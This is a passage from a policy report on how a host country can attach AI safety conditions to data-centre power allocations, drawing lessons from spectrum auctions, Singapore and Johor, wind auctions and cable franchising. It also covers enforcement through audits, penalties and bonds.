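If the regulator sets the duty, bidders can't win by exaggerating, so they compete on price and factor in the cost of the duty. The US auction of frequencies around 3.45 GHz, which closed in January 2022, is a useful comparison with Sweden. Next TV's *FCC's Latest 5G (3.45 GHz) Auction Closes, Grosses $21,888,007,794* reports that the FCC's acting chairwoman described its construction deadlines as "the most aggressive build-out obligations" for any 5G spectrum until then. Bidders still offered $21.9 billion, well above the $14.8 billion reserve.

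Companies therefore still bid despite the strict duties, although nobody knows how much more the spectrum would have sold for without them. The duties also didn't ensure that every winner used its spectrum quickly. EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company that had acquired some of the licences, was still not using them in September 2025, when it applied to sell them to AT&T. AT&T had the same frequencies working at 23,000 sites within weeks of getting temporary permission, according to the FCC (2026).

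A high price doesn't guarantee performance either. Larsson notes that in 2002 many phone companies across Europe, which had used both auctions and merit contests, wanted to change licence terms they had only just accepted. But a company that has paid billions for its licence loses much more by handing it back than Orange lost in Sweden.

### NextWave and the licence the regulator couldn't take back

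The threat to withdraw a licence works only if the law supports it, as the FCC learned from a company called NextWave. In 1996 the FCC reserved some mobile-phone licences for small businesses and let them pay in instalments. Net bids for the main reserved block reached $10.1 billion, according to the FCC's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. A year earlier, larger companies without instalment plans had paid $7.0 billion for two blocks, each as wide as the reserved one. Easy credit probably explains part of the difference. Bidders similarly promise very high royalties when they owe nothing until production starts.

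NextWave won 63 of these licences for about $4.74 billion, made a down payment and signed promissory notes for the rest. The FCC took a security interest in the licences, as a bank does in a mortgaged house, and made them subject to "automatic cancellation" if NextWave missed a payment.

Several winners then struggled to raise money. The FCC suspended the instalments and offered to let companies return licences in exchange for debt relief. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998 instead. It argued that the licences had been worth less than $1 billion by the time it received them, and a bankruptcy court initially let it keep them for $1.02 billion. After an appeal court overturned that decision, NextWave offered to pay the roughly $4.3 billion it still owed. The FCC refused, declared that the licences had been cancelled automatically when the company missed its October 1998 deadline, and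 prepared to auction them again.

The US Supreme Court ruled against the FCC in January 2003. American bankruptcy law forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company hasn't paid a debt that bankruptcy can wipe out. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for cancelling, since prompt payment showed that a company was fit to use the spectrum. Scalia (2003), writing for the court in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, held that the motive was irrelevant. Government bodies nearly always have some further purpose, so an exception for good motives would leave the rule with almost no effect. He also held that money owed for a licence is still a debt when paying it is a condition of the licence. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that a government could then never enforce its claim on a licence it had sold on credit to a buyer that went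 bankrupt.

The FCC and NextWave settled in 2004, eight years after the auction. The FCC recovered about $1.68 billion in cash, and NextWave gave up at least 90% of the spectrum, counting licences it had already sold. Much of the spectrum had gone unused during those eight years.

In *Lessons From The NextWave Saga*, Rogovin and Citron (2005), both former FCC lawyers, trace the problem to the FCC's double role as regulator and lender, which invited the courts to treat it as a lender. They also point out that NextWave had not yet reached any deadline for building its network, so missed payments were the FCC's only ground for taking the licences back. By 2008 the FCC had ended instalment plans, and in the 700 MHz auction it required full payment about a month after the auction closed, before it would grant a licence.

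This matters for a host that collects its premium through monthly electricity bills, because it is a creditor for as long as the site draws power. In the United States, a public utility that disconnected a bankrupt operator over an unpaid premium might face the same objection if a court treated the connection agreement as a kind of licence. Failing to guard model weights isn't a debt, so a host could probably still withdraw capacity for that reason. Its case would be weaker if it had fined the operator for the breach and then withdrawn capacity because the fine was unpaid. Safety duties should therefore have early deadlines, and the contract should make a serious breach itself grounds for withdrawing capacity. Bankruptcy law differs between countries, so a host elsewhere would need to check its own.

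### EchoStar and the network that disappeared

A more recent American dispute concerned duties to build networks. In 2019 DISH, now part of EchoStar, promised to build a nationwide 5G network in connection with the merger of its rivals T-Mobile and Sprint. In return it wanted later construction deadlines for licences it already held. The FCC wrote the promises into those licences in 2020. One promise was to cover at least 70% of the population in its licensed areas by 14 June 2025, according to TV Tech's *FCC Opens Review of EchoStar’s 5G, Satellite Spectrum*.

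In September 2024, officials extended some of the deadlines. Fierce Network's *EchoStar* reports that the company got until December 2026 for four groups of licences and until June 2028 for its final targets. As a condition of the extension, EchoStar had to cover 80% of the US population and put 24,000 sites into service, and it certified in 2025 that it had done so, according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog.

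By then the FCC had a new chairman, Brendan Carr, who regarded the extension as a backroom deal. In May 2025 he opened an investigation and warned that EchoStar could lose its licences and owe large payments, according to Communications Daily's *Carr Opening Investigation Into EchoStar's 5G Buildout* (2025). EchoStar skipped interest payments, and newspapers reported that it was considering bankruptcy. It agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion in August and others to SpaceX for $17 billion in September. On the day EchoStar announced the SpaceX deal, Carr told his staff to close the investigation and find that the company had met its construction duties. Blair Levin, an analyst quoted in Communications Daily's *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals* (2025), thought the FCC would see the sales as proof that it had achieved its goal of forcing EchoStar to sell.

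The FCC approved both sales in May 2026. T-Mobile had asked it to cancel the licences EchoStar hadn't used, so that EchoStar wouldn't profit from them. The FCC refused because the licences were still active and the rules didn't forbid their sale (*Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation*, 2026). It gave AT&T more time to build on some of the frequencies, but less than AT&T had requested.

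To meet the construction duty in its licences, EchoStar had hired tower owners, fibre companies and builders. It now planned to run its phone service over AT&T's network, and contractors complained that it was refusing to pay them. The subsidiary that had signed their contracts didn't own the licences and wouldn't receive the proceeds from selling them. As a condition of approving the sales, the FCC required EchoStar to put $2.4 billion into a fund for these claims.

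That subsidiary filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026, after it and its affiliates had spent more than $13 billion on the network. In its court papers, it raised the possibility of an $8.8 billion loan from another EchoStar company counting as a claim on the fund, which would have left little for anyone else. The FCC's second *Applications of AT&T Mobility II LLC and EchoStar Corporation* order (2026) ruled this out in July and limited the fund to those who had done the work.

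The FCC got much of the spectrum into the hands of companies that wanted to use it, but it didn't get another national network with its own towers, which was the aim of the original condition. EchoStar missed that aim and still received some $40 billion for its licences. A data centre operator might break its safety promises and then sell the site at a large profit, because a live grid connection is valuable. A host could require operators to get its approval before any sale, as the FCC does, and make the buyer accept the unmet duties. It might also claim part of the gain.

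The dispute also shows how much enforcement depends on who holds office. Within a year, one set of officials granted the company an extension and another threatened to take its licences, although the company's progress had changed much less than its treatment. If a safety condition gave officials similar latitude, they could use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

### Which features made conditions hold

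Conditions seem to need a measurable duty. Verizon's critics could point to a blocked application, and Swedish officials knew the shortfall to within a few percentage points. But the Swedish companies also persuaded the regulator to change how it measured coverage, which was less conspicuous than changing the target. A host that adopts SL3 as its security standard should therefore also set in advance how compliance will be tested. The sample terms let an agency replace the measures required for SL3 every two years. They should add that the agency can't use an update to excuse an operator that is already failing.

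Deadlines worked best when companies had to give something in return for an extension. Sweden gave extra time and asked for almost nothing. The FCC's 2024 extension brought 24,000 sites into service, if EchoStar's certification was right, and in 2026 AT&T had to accept a faster schedule than it had proposed. A data centre operator that needs another six months for its security audit could, for example, agree in return not to host any covered model until the audit is complete. Early checkpoints also help, because a regulator that waits for one distant deadline will discover a failure when most of the money is spent and few good choices remain.

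The threat of withdrawal was believable when someone else was ready to use the asset. AT&T and SpaceX were willing to pay billions for EchoStar's frequencies, so losing them would have hurt EchoStar and done the public little harm. In Sweden, the industry was in a slump and one of four licence holders had already left, so taking another licence would have reduced competition. A host with a queue of applicants is closer to the American case than the Swedish one. However, a new company can use a phone frequency without the old company's masts, while data centre capacity is of little use to anyone who doesn't control the building, so a host would probably do better to force a sale or reduce the site's power than to cancel the award.

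### Where the comparison fails

A phone company that wants American customers needs American frequencies, so it has to accept the FCC's conditions even if it dislikes them. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model in one country and sell it in another, so a host that imposed conditions as firmly as the FCC does would be overestimating its bargaining power.

Coverage is also far easier to measure than a model's safety. An engineer can drive a road with a test phone and record whether it has a signal, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the drive. No comparable test exists for whether a model will deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Evaluators may disagree, and their findings apply to one version of a model, which the developer may replace within months. Security is in between because an assessor can inspect locks and attempt a break-in but can't prove that a more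 skilled thief would fail.

A spectrum licence usually binds the company that provides the service. Verizon held the C block, ran the network and made the request to Google, so the FCC had only one company to deal with. At most of the sites described here, the award would go to an operator that doesn't train models, and the operator would have to pass the duties on through its contracts. The D block is the nearest equivalent, because its winner would have had to meet the needs of a partner it didn't control. Nobody bid the reserve price for it.

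A duty to build coverage makes a phone company do more of what it already wants to do, because more coverage brings in more customers. Some safety conditions, such as protecting model weights from theft by rivals, also serve a developer's own interests. A developer has much less to gain from letting a government's evaluator delay a release by three weeks, so a host should expect more resistance to that term than the FCC met over coverage.

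## How much a host can ask before projects go elsewhere

An AI company that dislikes one host's terms can usually build in another country, so how much a host can ask depends on how much better its site is than the company's next choice.

### The most a bidder will give up

Let V be what the host's site is worth to a bidder, and N what the bidder's next best site is worth after any fees and conditions there. If the host charges fees F and its conditions cost the bidder C, the bidder accepts when

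V − F − C ≥ N

which is the same as

F + C ≤ V − N

V − N is the location rent, the extra profit a project earns at one site over its next best site. If the host's fees and the cost of meeting its conditions add up to more than this, the project will go elsewhere.

Suppose a 50 MW site earns $100 more per kilowatt (kW) per month than a site across the border, after allowing for differences in cost. Its location rent is 50,000 × $100 × 12, or $60 million a year. If the host takes $50 million of that in fees, $10 million is left to cover the conditions. The round-the-clock guards estimated earlier for SL3 would fit within that, at about $5 million, but the developer's software work might not. A host that mainly wants safety should therefore charge less than bidders are willing to pay.

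Location rent differs from bidder to bidder, so a host awarding one site needs only one bidder that can afford its terms. Singapore made four awards in August and needed four such bidders.

The company that profits from the location may not be the one that pays for the conditions. For example, the developer bears the cost of the evaluation term. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, delaying its release by three weeks costs about $58 million, almost a year's location rent in the example. The developer would then offer the operator less for the space, or go elsewhere. The cost could be close to zero if the evaluators worked while the developer was still running its own tests, so a host should let evaluators start then.

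### Singapore and Johor in figures

Published prices can replace part of the $100 assumption. DC Hub's *Singapore data center market* cites the property company CBRE's figure for Singapore's average asking price in early 2026, which was $403 per kW per month, excluding electricity. *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction* (Ngo, 2025) reports building costs of $14.53 per watt in Singapore and $11.37 in Kuala Lumpur. Spread over 20 years at 8% interest, the difference in building costs comes to about $27 per kW per month.

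Large leases in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, are mostly private deals, so the table below shows four possible prices. A Johor price of $276 would give the $100 advantage assumed above.

Delays in opening also reduce a site's value. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the returns on a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries and estimated that a one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Scaled to 50 MW, the loss is $275 million, equivalent to roughly $33 million a year over the model's 12 years at its 6% discount rate.

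| Assumed Johor price per kW per month | Location rent of 50 MW in Singapore, per year | If Johor opens a year later | If Johor opens a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $106 million | $138 million | $73 million |
| $250 | $76 million | $108 million | $43 million |
| $300 | $46 million | $78 million | $13 million |
| $350 | $16 million | $48 million | −$17 million |

The last column is probably the most realistic. Singapore took almost nine months to run its second call, and DayOne's site from the pilot call took about three years to reach its first phase. In Johor, one operator reported finishing a data centre in eight months with prefabricated parts, according to DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025).

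The figures are also rough, and several of the omissions make Singapore look better than it should. Customers that lease tens of megawatts usually pay less than the asking price. The figures leave out land costs and also the price of electricity, which tenants pay separately and would take into account. The Carnegie model doesn't cover Singapore or Malaysia, and its conclusions are presented as tentative.

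Singapore's prices are high partly because the government releases so little capacity. If it released ten times as much, prices and the location rent would both fall. A host therefore has to choose between strict terms on a few sites and looser terms on many.

### Where projects went when Singapore stopped building

Singapore's pause from 2019 to 2022 is the closest thing to an experiment on leakage, the movement of projects or computing work to places without the conditions. The obvious alternatives were Johor and Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride away.

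Johor had 10 MW of data centre capacity at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional economic research office AMRO, gives 397 MW for 2024. By the first half of 2026 Johor had 1,110 MW, up 24% in six months, according to EdgeProp's *Johor leads Apac data centre boom, Malaysia tops construction* (2026). DC Byte counted 8 MW in Batam in mid-2025, but Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*, which relies on satellite images and company statements, puts a single site there at 33 MW by May 2025 and 72 MW by April 2026.

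| Date | Johor, MW in operation | Batam, MW in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 | |
| 2024 | 397 | |
| Mid-2025 | 487 | 8 to 33 |
| End of 2025 | About 895 | |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 | At least 72 |

These counts come from different firms, so part of the jump in late 2025 may be due to differences in what each firm included. Even so, Johor now has about as much live capacity as Singapore, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in EdgeProp's *Johor leads Asia-Pacific data centre pipeline* (2026).

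Singapore's pause on approving data centres clearly helped Johor. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) describes Johor as the overwhelming beneficiary and puts the benefit at $35 billion. Nearly all of Johor's growth came after Singapore had started approving data centres again, but a delayed effect is plausible because construction takes time and Singapore awarded only about 80 MW between the pause and August 2026. The AI boom came in the same years and would have sent developers looking for large sites anyway.

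AMRO lists Johor's advantages as the lowest average electricity price among Southeast Asia's five main economies, ample spare generating capacity, abundant water, little earthquake risk and access to Singapore's undersea cables and skilled workers. Malaysia also gives generous tax breaks, and both American and Chinese companies see it as neutral ground. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, attributes the growth in data centres to outside demand for AI and a series of improvised Malaysian policies.

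Much of what Johor has built would never have fitted in Singapore. One DayOne campus there grew from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 473 MW in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. That is far more than Singapore awarded in its two calls combined. DayOne also builds in Singapore. DC Byte finds that companies increasingly use both places, keeping work that needs fast connections or strict regulation in Singapore and expanding in Johor.

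A pause is also much harsher than a condition. During the pause, no company could build in Singapore at any price, so even projects with a very high location rent had to leave. A condition that cost a project less than its location rent would not have driven it away. Johor's growth is therefore good evidence that a neighbour can absorb projects quickly, but we can't infer much from it about how many would leave over a $10 million security requirement.

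AMRO suggests that the sustainability terms Singapore introduced after the pause may suit the giant cloud companies less well than some operators that rent to many smaller customers. If safety terms had the same effect, the largest AI projects would leave first. But Microsoft won a place in the pilot call, so strict terms don't always keep such companies away.

For AI safety, the amount of computing power available elsewhere is more worrying than the number of companies that leave. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's campus has as much computing power as 584,000 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, it could complete the larger of the training runs already discussed, which needs 1.5 × 10^27 operations, in about 74 days. A developer that refused Singapore's terms could therefore do its most advanced training just over the border.

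### Malaysia's own limits

Johor has become more selective about data centres as more have been built there. The state rejected about 30% of the data centre applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators hadn't shown that they would use resources sustainably. In July 2025 Malaysia changed its electricity prices, which AMRO expected to raise data centres' bills by 10% to 14%. Late that year Johor banned two types of data centre that use extreme amounts of water.

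In November 2026 Johor's chief minister said the state had approved 21 million litres of treated water a day for 19 data centres that had asked for 73 million (Free Malaysia Today, *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres*, 2026). New projects there must also show where their electricity will come from, and renewable energy is increasingly a requirement. Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur, wants 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling.

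Johor kept adding capacity in 2026 despite these limits, and Knight Frank found only 0.7% of Johor's rental space vacant, against 4.9% in Singapore. Companies evidently still earn enough there to accept stricter terms. But an analyst at the property firm Savills, quoted by AsiaOne, sees more interest in Thailand. The ratings firm S&P thinks rising costs are narrowing Johor's advantage (Lim, 2026, *Johor’s proximity to Singapore remains key to drive data centre investments*).

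Each new limit in Johor lowers N, the value of the next best site, which makes Singapore's terms look less demanding. That helps Singapore less with AI projects than with others. Malaysia's prime minister told parliament in February 2026 that the country had stopped new data centres with no link to AI, but that projects bringing advanced technology were "easily approved", according to EdgeProp's *Non-AI data centre investments curbed over water, energy concerns*. Malaysia is therefore keenest to attract the companies that it is most important for a safety condition to cover.

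### Wind auctions that nobody entered

A government that asks for more than the location rent may get no bids. Denmark, for example, received none in an offshore wind auction that closed in December 2024, covering three North Sea sites with room for at least 3 GW. It had offered no subsidy, asked bidders to compete on yearly payments to the state and reserved a 20% stake in each project for itself. Bidders would also have had to meet environmental and labour requirements.

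Market conditions, as well as the terms, may have kept companies away. Turbines and borrowing had become more expensive since the boom in offshore wind, and companies weren't sure they could sell so much electricity at a good price. In 2025 the Danish government offered subsidies of up to 55 billion kroner for new auctions and eased other terms, such as the construction deadlines. Because it made both changes together, no one will be able to tell from later bids whether the money or the terms had kept companies away.

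In August 2025, nobody bid for two German offshore wind sites with room for 2.5 GW. Bids would have been scored out of 100, with 60 points for the payment offered and 40 for qualities such as training places and quieter construction. The same scoring system had attracted winning bids in 2023 and 2024, so the quality criteria alone can't explain the failure.

Germany also sells some wind sites on price alone, and bids for those collapsed too. Companies offered €12.6 billion for 7 GW in 2023, or €1.8 billion per GW. In June 2025 only two companies competed for a 1 GW site, and the winner paid €180 million. A 90% fall in the price per GW without any quality criteria suggests that market conditions caused most of the decline in bids.

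The terms still mattered at the margin. When a site is worth billions more than the alternatives, bidders can absorb an expensive requirement by offering less money. Once that surplus is gone, they can't lower their bids any further, and even a modest requirement may keep them away. A host that writes safety terms during an AI boom may award the capacity in a slump. It should decide in advance which fees it would cut first, so that officials under pressure to find a bidder don't cut the safety conditions first.

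### What gives a host more influence

A fast connection is the most valuable thing most hosts can offer. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs an American site more than a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million) or the loss of typical state tax breaks ($338 million). This is partly because chips and servers, which cost much the same everywhere, make up about 80% of a data centre's up-front cost. By the same model, BC Hydro's minimum premium of 10% would cost a 100 MW site at American electricity prices about $44 million over its life, roughly as much as a one-month delay.

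Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second of the ten countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, below Finland, Canada and India. A host that can save companies a year can therefore ask for a lot, provided its own safety review doesn't use up the time saved.

Cheap power helps a host less than officials often assume, because electricity costs are less than 10% of an AI data centre's revenue in the United States. Cheap power matters more when data centres are less profitable.

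Physical and legal stability can be worth as much as speed. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. In the Carnegie model, an Emirati site is normally worth 3.5% more than an American one, but a short war that delayed construction by six months and raised building and insurance costs would make it worth 1.7% less. Bidders will also offer less to a government that can rewrite a licence at short notice, because they can't move a data centre once it's built and the host could then impose terms they would have refused at the start. The earlier sample terms reduce this risk by limiting how often the agency can update the security measures.

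A willing host also gains bargaining power when other places refuse data centres. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across ten states. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new sites. JLL, a property consultancy, estimates that 57% of projects worldwide were delayed by at least three months in 2025, with residents' objections among the causes. The United States has built quickly largely because companies could choose friendly states, and each refusal narrows that choice.

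A town's refusal may only send a project to the next county, however, so the nearest willing host gains most. A government may also persuade developers to accept evaluation access and then lose the site in a local vote because residents object to the noise or their electricity bills.

### What weakens it

Developers can easily do without a host that has little capacity. A developer that needs several gigawatts won't change how it releases models to get 50 MW, even if 50 MW is enough to train one. It can leave the site to a company with less to lose from the conditions.

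How much a host can ask also depends on the kind of work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the time data takes to travel to and from the user is unimportant for most current uses of AI, and that training doesn't need users nearby. DC Byte expects Singapore to keep work for banks and other regulated customers, while energy-intensive training may move to its neighbours. Safety conditions on training therefore apply to the work that can leave most easily. A host has more influence over models that serve its own hospitals, banks and government, particularly if the law requires the data to stay in the country. This is a good reason for the conditions to cover models that a developer runs at the site as well as those it trains there.

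Rival governments can also draw projects away with tax breaks. According to the Carnegie paper, India's 20-year tax holiday could be worth more than $500 million to an eligible 100 MW site, about as much as a one-year head start. Malaysia lets new data centre companies choose between deducting an allowance of 60% or 100% of their capital spending and paying a special tax rate of 10% or 15%. A small host can't outspend a large country on subsidies, but it may not need to if it approves projects in half the time, because a rival would have to spend a great deal of public money to match that.

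### Joint standards and the temptation to undercut

Hosts could avoid much of the problem by imposing the same condition together. If the hosts of both sites in the earlier formula require a measure that costs the bidder C, the bidder compares V − F − C with N − C. C cancels out, so a shared condition uses up none of the location rent. Companies could still build less overall, but the condition would give them no reason to move.

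Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies that would build, supply and govern AI infrastructure together. Their main aim is to keep most of the world's compute in democratic countries, and they criticise the EU for focusing on regulating American companies. Even so, they recommend common standards for transparency and incident reporting, common rules for outside testing, and mutual recognition of safety tests. They argue that these measures would prevent differing national rules from slowing companies down.

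Mutual recognition is probably the most useful of these ideas for a small host. A developer could pass one security audit or model evaluation and use the result in every member country. This would cut the cost of meeting the condition and give companies a reason to want the coalition to last. The paper does not settle details such as which countries would join each agreement and what would happen to a member that stopped enforcing the rules.

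A host that has agreed to a shared safety condition would often be tempted to drop it. Suppose two hosts with identical sites compete for ten projects, each worth $20 million a year to the host in taxes and fees, and the condition costs each company $5 million a year. If both hosts keep the condition, each gets five projects and $100 million a year. If one drops it, that host could attract all ten projects and earn $200 million. If the other then drops it too, each is back to $100 million, but without the safety condition. Most of the people whom a stolen or dangerous model might harm live in other countries, so neither government would bear all the harm from dropping the condition.

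Hosts are less tempted to drop the condition when both are short of capacity. If each has room for only five projects, a host that drops the condition can't take any from its neighbour. At most it can charge its own five companies $5 million more each, a gain of $25 million instead of $100 million. Agreements are therefore easier to reach while power and land are scarce, and hosts should try to make them before new power stations and lines open.

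Members could also undercut each other quietly by inspecting less strictly, much as Sweden's regulator changed how it measured phone coverage. A shared list of auditors, joint inspections and published results would make this harder. Other members could refuse to recognise certificates from a country that had become lax.

A coalition of democracies would also leave out important rivals. The Emirates come first in the Carnegie ranking, and the paper recommends working with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily. In Southeast Asia, Singapore would gain most from an agreement with Malaysia and Indonesia. Singapore and Malaysia could discuss one through their joint special economic zone, which covers Johor. But Chai finds that Chinese computing work in Malaysia may rival or exceed American work once shared data centres are counted. Malaysia might agree to common rules on guards and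 break-ins but refuse to let an evaluator with ties to one side test the other side's models.

### Whether leakage matters equally for each condition

Security conditions are the least likely to drive companies away, because they cost little compared with a site's revenue and developers have their own reasons to protect their model weights. But if a developer does move some of its work to a poorly guarded site, strong security at the first site no longer protects the model, because a thief needs only one copy. Joint standards are therefore especially valuable for security.

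Incident reporting is also a light burden, and the host can keep some of its benefit when a developer moves only part of its work abroad. If the developer trains its model abroad but serves customers from the host's site, it still has to report a theft of the weights wherever the theft happens. If the developer leaves altogether, the host loses those reports, though the EU and California may still receive some of them under their own laws. The operator's reports of break-ins and tampering cover only the host's site, so they don't help with projects that have left.

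Evaluation access is the condition most likely to make a developer leave, because it can delay a release and expose trade secrets. But a test examines the model rather than the building, so people everywhere benefit if a developer accepts the condition at even one site where it runs its best model. The location of its other computers then matters much less. Losing the project also does little harm to safety if another government already tests the model thoroughly. The danger is that developers with good test results would accept the condition while those with something to hide would go to Johor or the Gulf. A host could then report excellent results for every model it had tested without having tested the most dangerous ones.

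## Enforcing the conditions and closing ways around them

Once a company has won a grid connection, it no longer has rivals, but the host still needs it to keep the promises it made while bidding. Economists have long disagreed about how far competition at the bidding stage can ensure that the winner later keeps its promises.

### Oakland's cable franchise

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz challenged the usual case for regulating services such as water and electricity. Even if one company can serve a town most cheaply, several can compete for the right to do so. If enough companies bid and the town awards the franchise to the lowest bidder, the price falls to a competitive level without a regulator to set it, as Crocker and Masten (1996) explain in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*. By the same reasoning, a host with three good bidders could let them compete on safety,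 write the winner's offer into the contract and do without an AI regulator.

Williamson (1976) replied in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* that the argument weakens once the winner has built something. No long contract covers every event, so the two sides will have to bargain again. By then the winner has specialised equipment and experienced staff, so no outsider can compete to replace it on equal terms.

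His main example was cable television in Oakland, California, which Williamson (1985) describes again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*. In 1970 the city asked companies to bid the lowest monthly fee for a basic service. Focus Cable bid $1.70, about half the next bid, and won. The city had put off setting the price of an extended service, and it later approved a further $4.45 for it. More than 90% of subscribers took the extended service, so most subscribers paid $6.15 a month.

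Focus had three years to finish the network. It had posted a $100,000 bond and had to pay $750 for each day of delay. When it fell behind and asked for easier terms, city staff considered enforcing the contract, negotiating, inviting other companies or taking over the system. They expected enforcement to bring complaints and perhaps a lawsuit, and they doubted another company would offer more, so the city negotiated. It let Focus activate one cable instead of two, extended the deadline, raised the charge for additional connections and cut the fine to $250 a day for a few months. The fine came to $36,000. Under the original terms it would have been at least 20 times as much, which might have bankrupted the company.

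Williamson concedes that Oakland had more trouble than most cities, and later studies summarised by Crocker and Masten are more favourable to franchising. Robin Prager found that winners in 92 Massachusetts communities generally kept their promises. Mark Zupan studied 66 cable systems and found that companies rarely broke their promises and that unforeseen events caused most renegotiations. But more than a fifth of communities in a national survey by Prager reported problems such as major disputes, delays or poor quality. Of 3,516 communities nationwide, only seven replaced their supplier when the franchise came up for renewal.

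Cable companies behaved fairly well even though cities almost never replaced them. Zupan credits their reputations, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the possibility that a city would run the service itself. Prager found that communities were more satisfied with large companies that ran many systems, which had more business to lose elsewhere. A host would need similar pressures to hold data centre companies to its conditions.

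### After the chips are installed

Before an award, the host has several bidders and each bidder has other possible sites. Afterwards, the operator owns a building and a grid connection that it can't move, and the host would need years to replace the operator, so each can exploit the other. The operator might say that its tenant refuses the SL3 audit and ask for another year, or the host might add duties that the operator would have rejected as a bidder.

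The most expensive parts of a data centre, the chips and servers, can be moved, unlike those of a cable network. Williamson thought franchise bidding had more promise where equipment can move and has an active second-hand market, as in trucking. But a 50 MW site full of H100s brings in about $2 million a day at the rent assumed earlier, and the chips earn nothing while they are being moved. A three-month move would therefore lose about $180 million in revenue, even if another site had power ready. A developer in the middle of a lease would accept substantial burdens to avoid that loss.

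A site that only trains models is also easier to penalise than Oakland's cable company was, because it has no local subscribers. If the host cuts power to the site, the host loses revenue and perhaps some jobs, but nobody nearby loses a service. The host no longer has this advantage once the site starts serving local hospitals and banks.

Demsetz's argument works best for promises that are easy to measure and unlikely to change, such as a premium on electricity. Williamson's applies most strongly to evaluation access, because models and tests will change many times during a lease. A host can use competition to obtain good promises, but it should budget for a regulator to enforce them.

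### Finding out about a breach

An audit compares a company's records and controls with the required standard, usually on a date the company knows in advance. An unannounced inspection is better at finding problems that staff would fix before an audit, such as a cage door propped open, but it reveals little about software. Companies' own reports can cover events that no outsider could see, but only if the companies are honest. An employee may know that a manager faked the audit evidence, but could lose their job for reporting it.

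These methods are more useful together. Suppose that in one year an audit has a 10% chance of exposing a deliberate breach, an inspection 10% and an employee 7%. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.93) ≈ 25%

If better protection and a reward raised the employee's figure to 30%, the total would rise to 43%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and a host could do the same. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious risks, but a host would also need to protect the operator's guards, technicians and contractors. Rewards attract some false accusations, so the agency has to investigate before it penalises anyone.

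### A ladder of penalties

A host that can only issue a small fine or close the site will usually issue the small fine. It needs several steps in between, set out in the draft contract so that bidders know them.

| Penalty | What the company loses | Would a host use it at a site serving hospitals or banks? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money, perhaps after a long appeal | Yes |
| Continuing bond | Money that a bank has already promised to the host | Yes |
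| Exclusion from later rounds | The chance of more capacity | Yes, if it expects to hold more rounds |
| Reduced power | Rent, from the first day | Only in halls without essential services |
| Termination | The site | Almost never, unless another operator can take over |

Exclusion matters most to companies that expect to bid again. Equinix won capacity in both of Singapore's calls, so it has more reason to protect its record there than a company planning a single project. Exclusion also hurts the host by reducing competition, for example from three bidders to two.

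Reducing a site's power can be quite a precise penalty. British Columbia's winners already have to cope with short reductions in power on a day's notice. A 10% cut lasting 90 days would cost the 50 MW site about $18 million in rent. An operator with hospital customers might spread the hospitals' servers through every hall, so that officials could never cut the power to any hall. The contract should therefore require the operator to keep essential services in named halls with their own meters. Officials could then restrict power to the training halls without affecting a hospital's records.

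Few governments would carry out a threat to close a site that processes bank payments, and the operator would know it. Stopping the operator from taking new customers is a more believable threat. For a very serious breach, the contract could let the host appoint a manager to keep the site running until another company buys it.

### How large a bond has to be

Let G be what a company gains from a breach, p the chance that the host detects it and P the penalty. The company expects to pay pP, so the penalty deters a company that cares only about money when

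pP > G, or P > G / p

If a company would gain $20 million by breaking a condition and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $80 million to deter it. If the chance of detection rises to 43%, a penalty of about $46 million is enough. Better checking therefore allows a much smaller bond.

BC Hydro's bid security for a 50 MW project is about US$0.9 million, so the bond in the example is roughly 90 times as large. BC Hydro also returns the deposit once the power is on. Even if it held the deposit for the life of the site, at a 25% detection rate the deposit would deter only breaches worth less than about $225,000, which is under three hours' rent at the H100 site. A host would therefore need a separate bond to enforce safety promises.

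Singapore's maximum fine comes closer to deterring a breach. An operator whose only business there was a 50 MW site, let at the average asking price given earlier, would earn about $240 million a year, so a fine of 10% of turnover would be $24 million. That would deter a breach worth $20 million to the operator only if IMDA had a better than 83% chance of detecting it.

A large company could afford an $80 million bond, which would cost $1.2 million a year if a bank charged 1.5% annually for the guarantee. A smaller operator might not find a bank willing to provide one. The host could accept a smaller bond and count other losses, such as lost rent and exclusion from later rounds, towards the $80 million. It shouldn't rely only on fining the company that signed the contract, which may own nothing except the lease. The company should also have to top up the bond after the host draws on it. Otherwise,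 it could treat the first payment as covering all later breaches.

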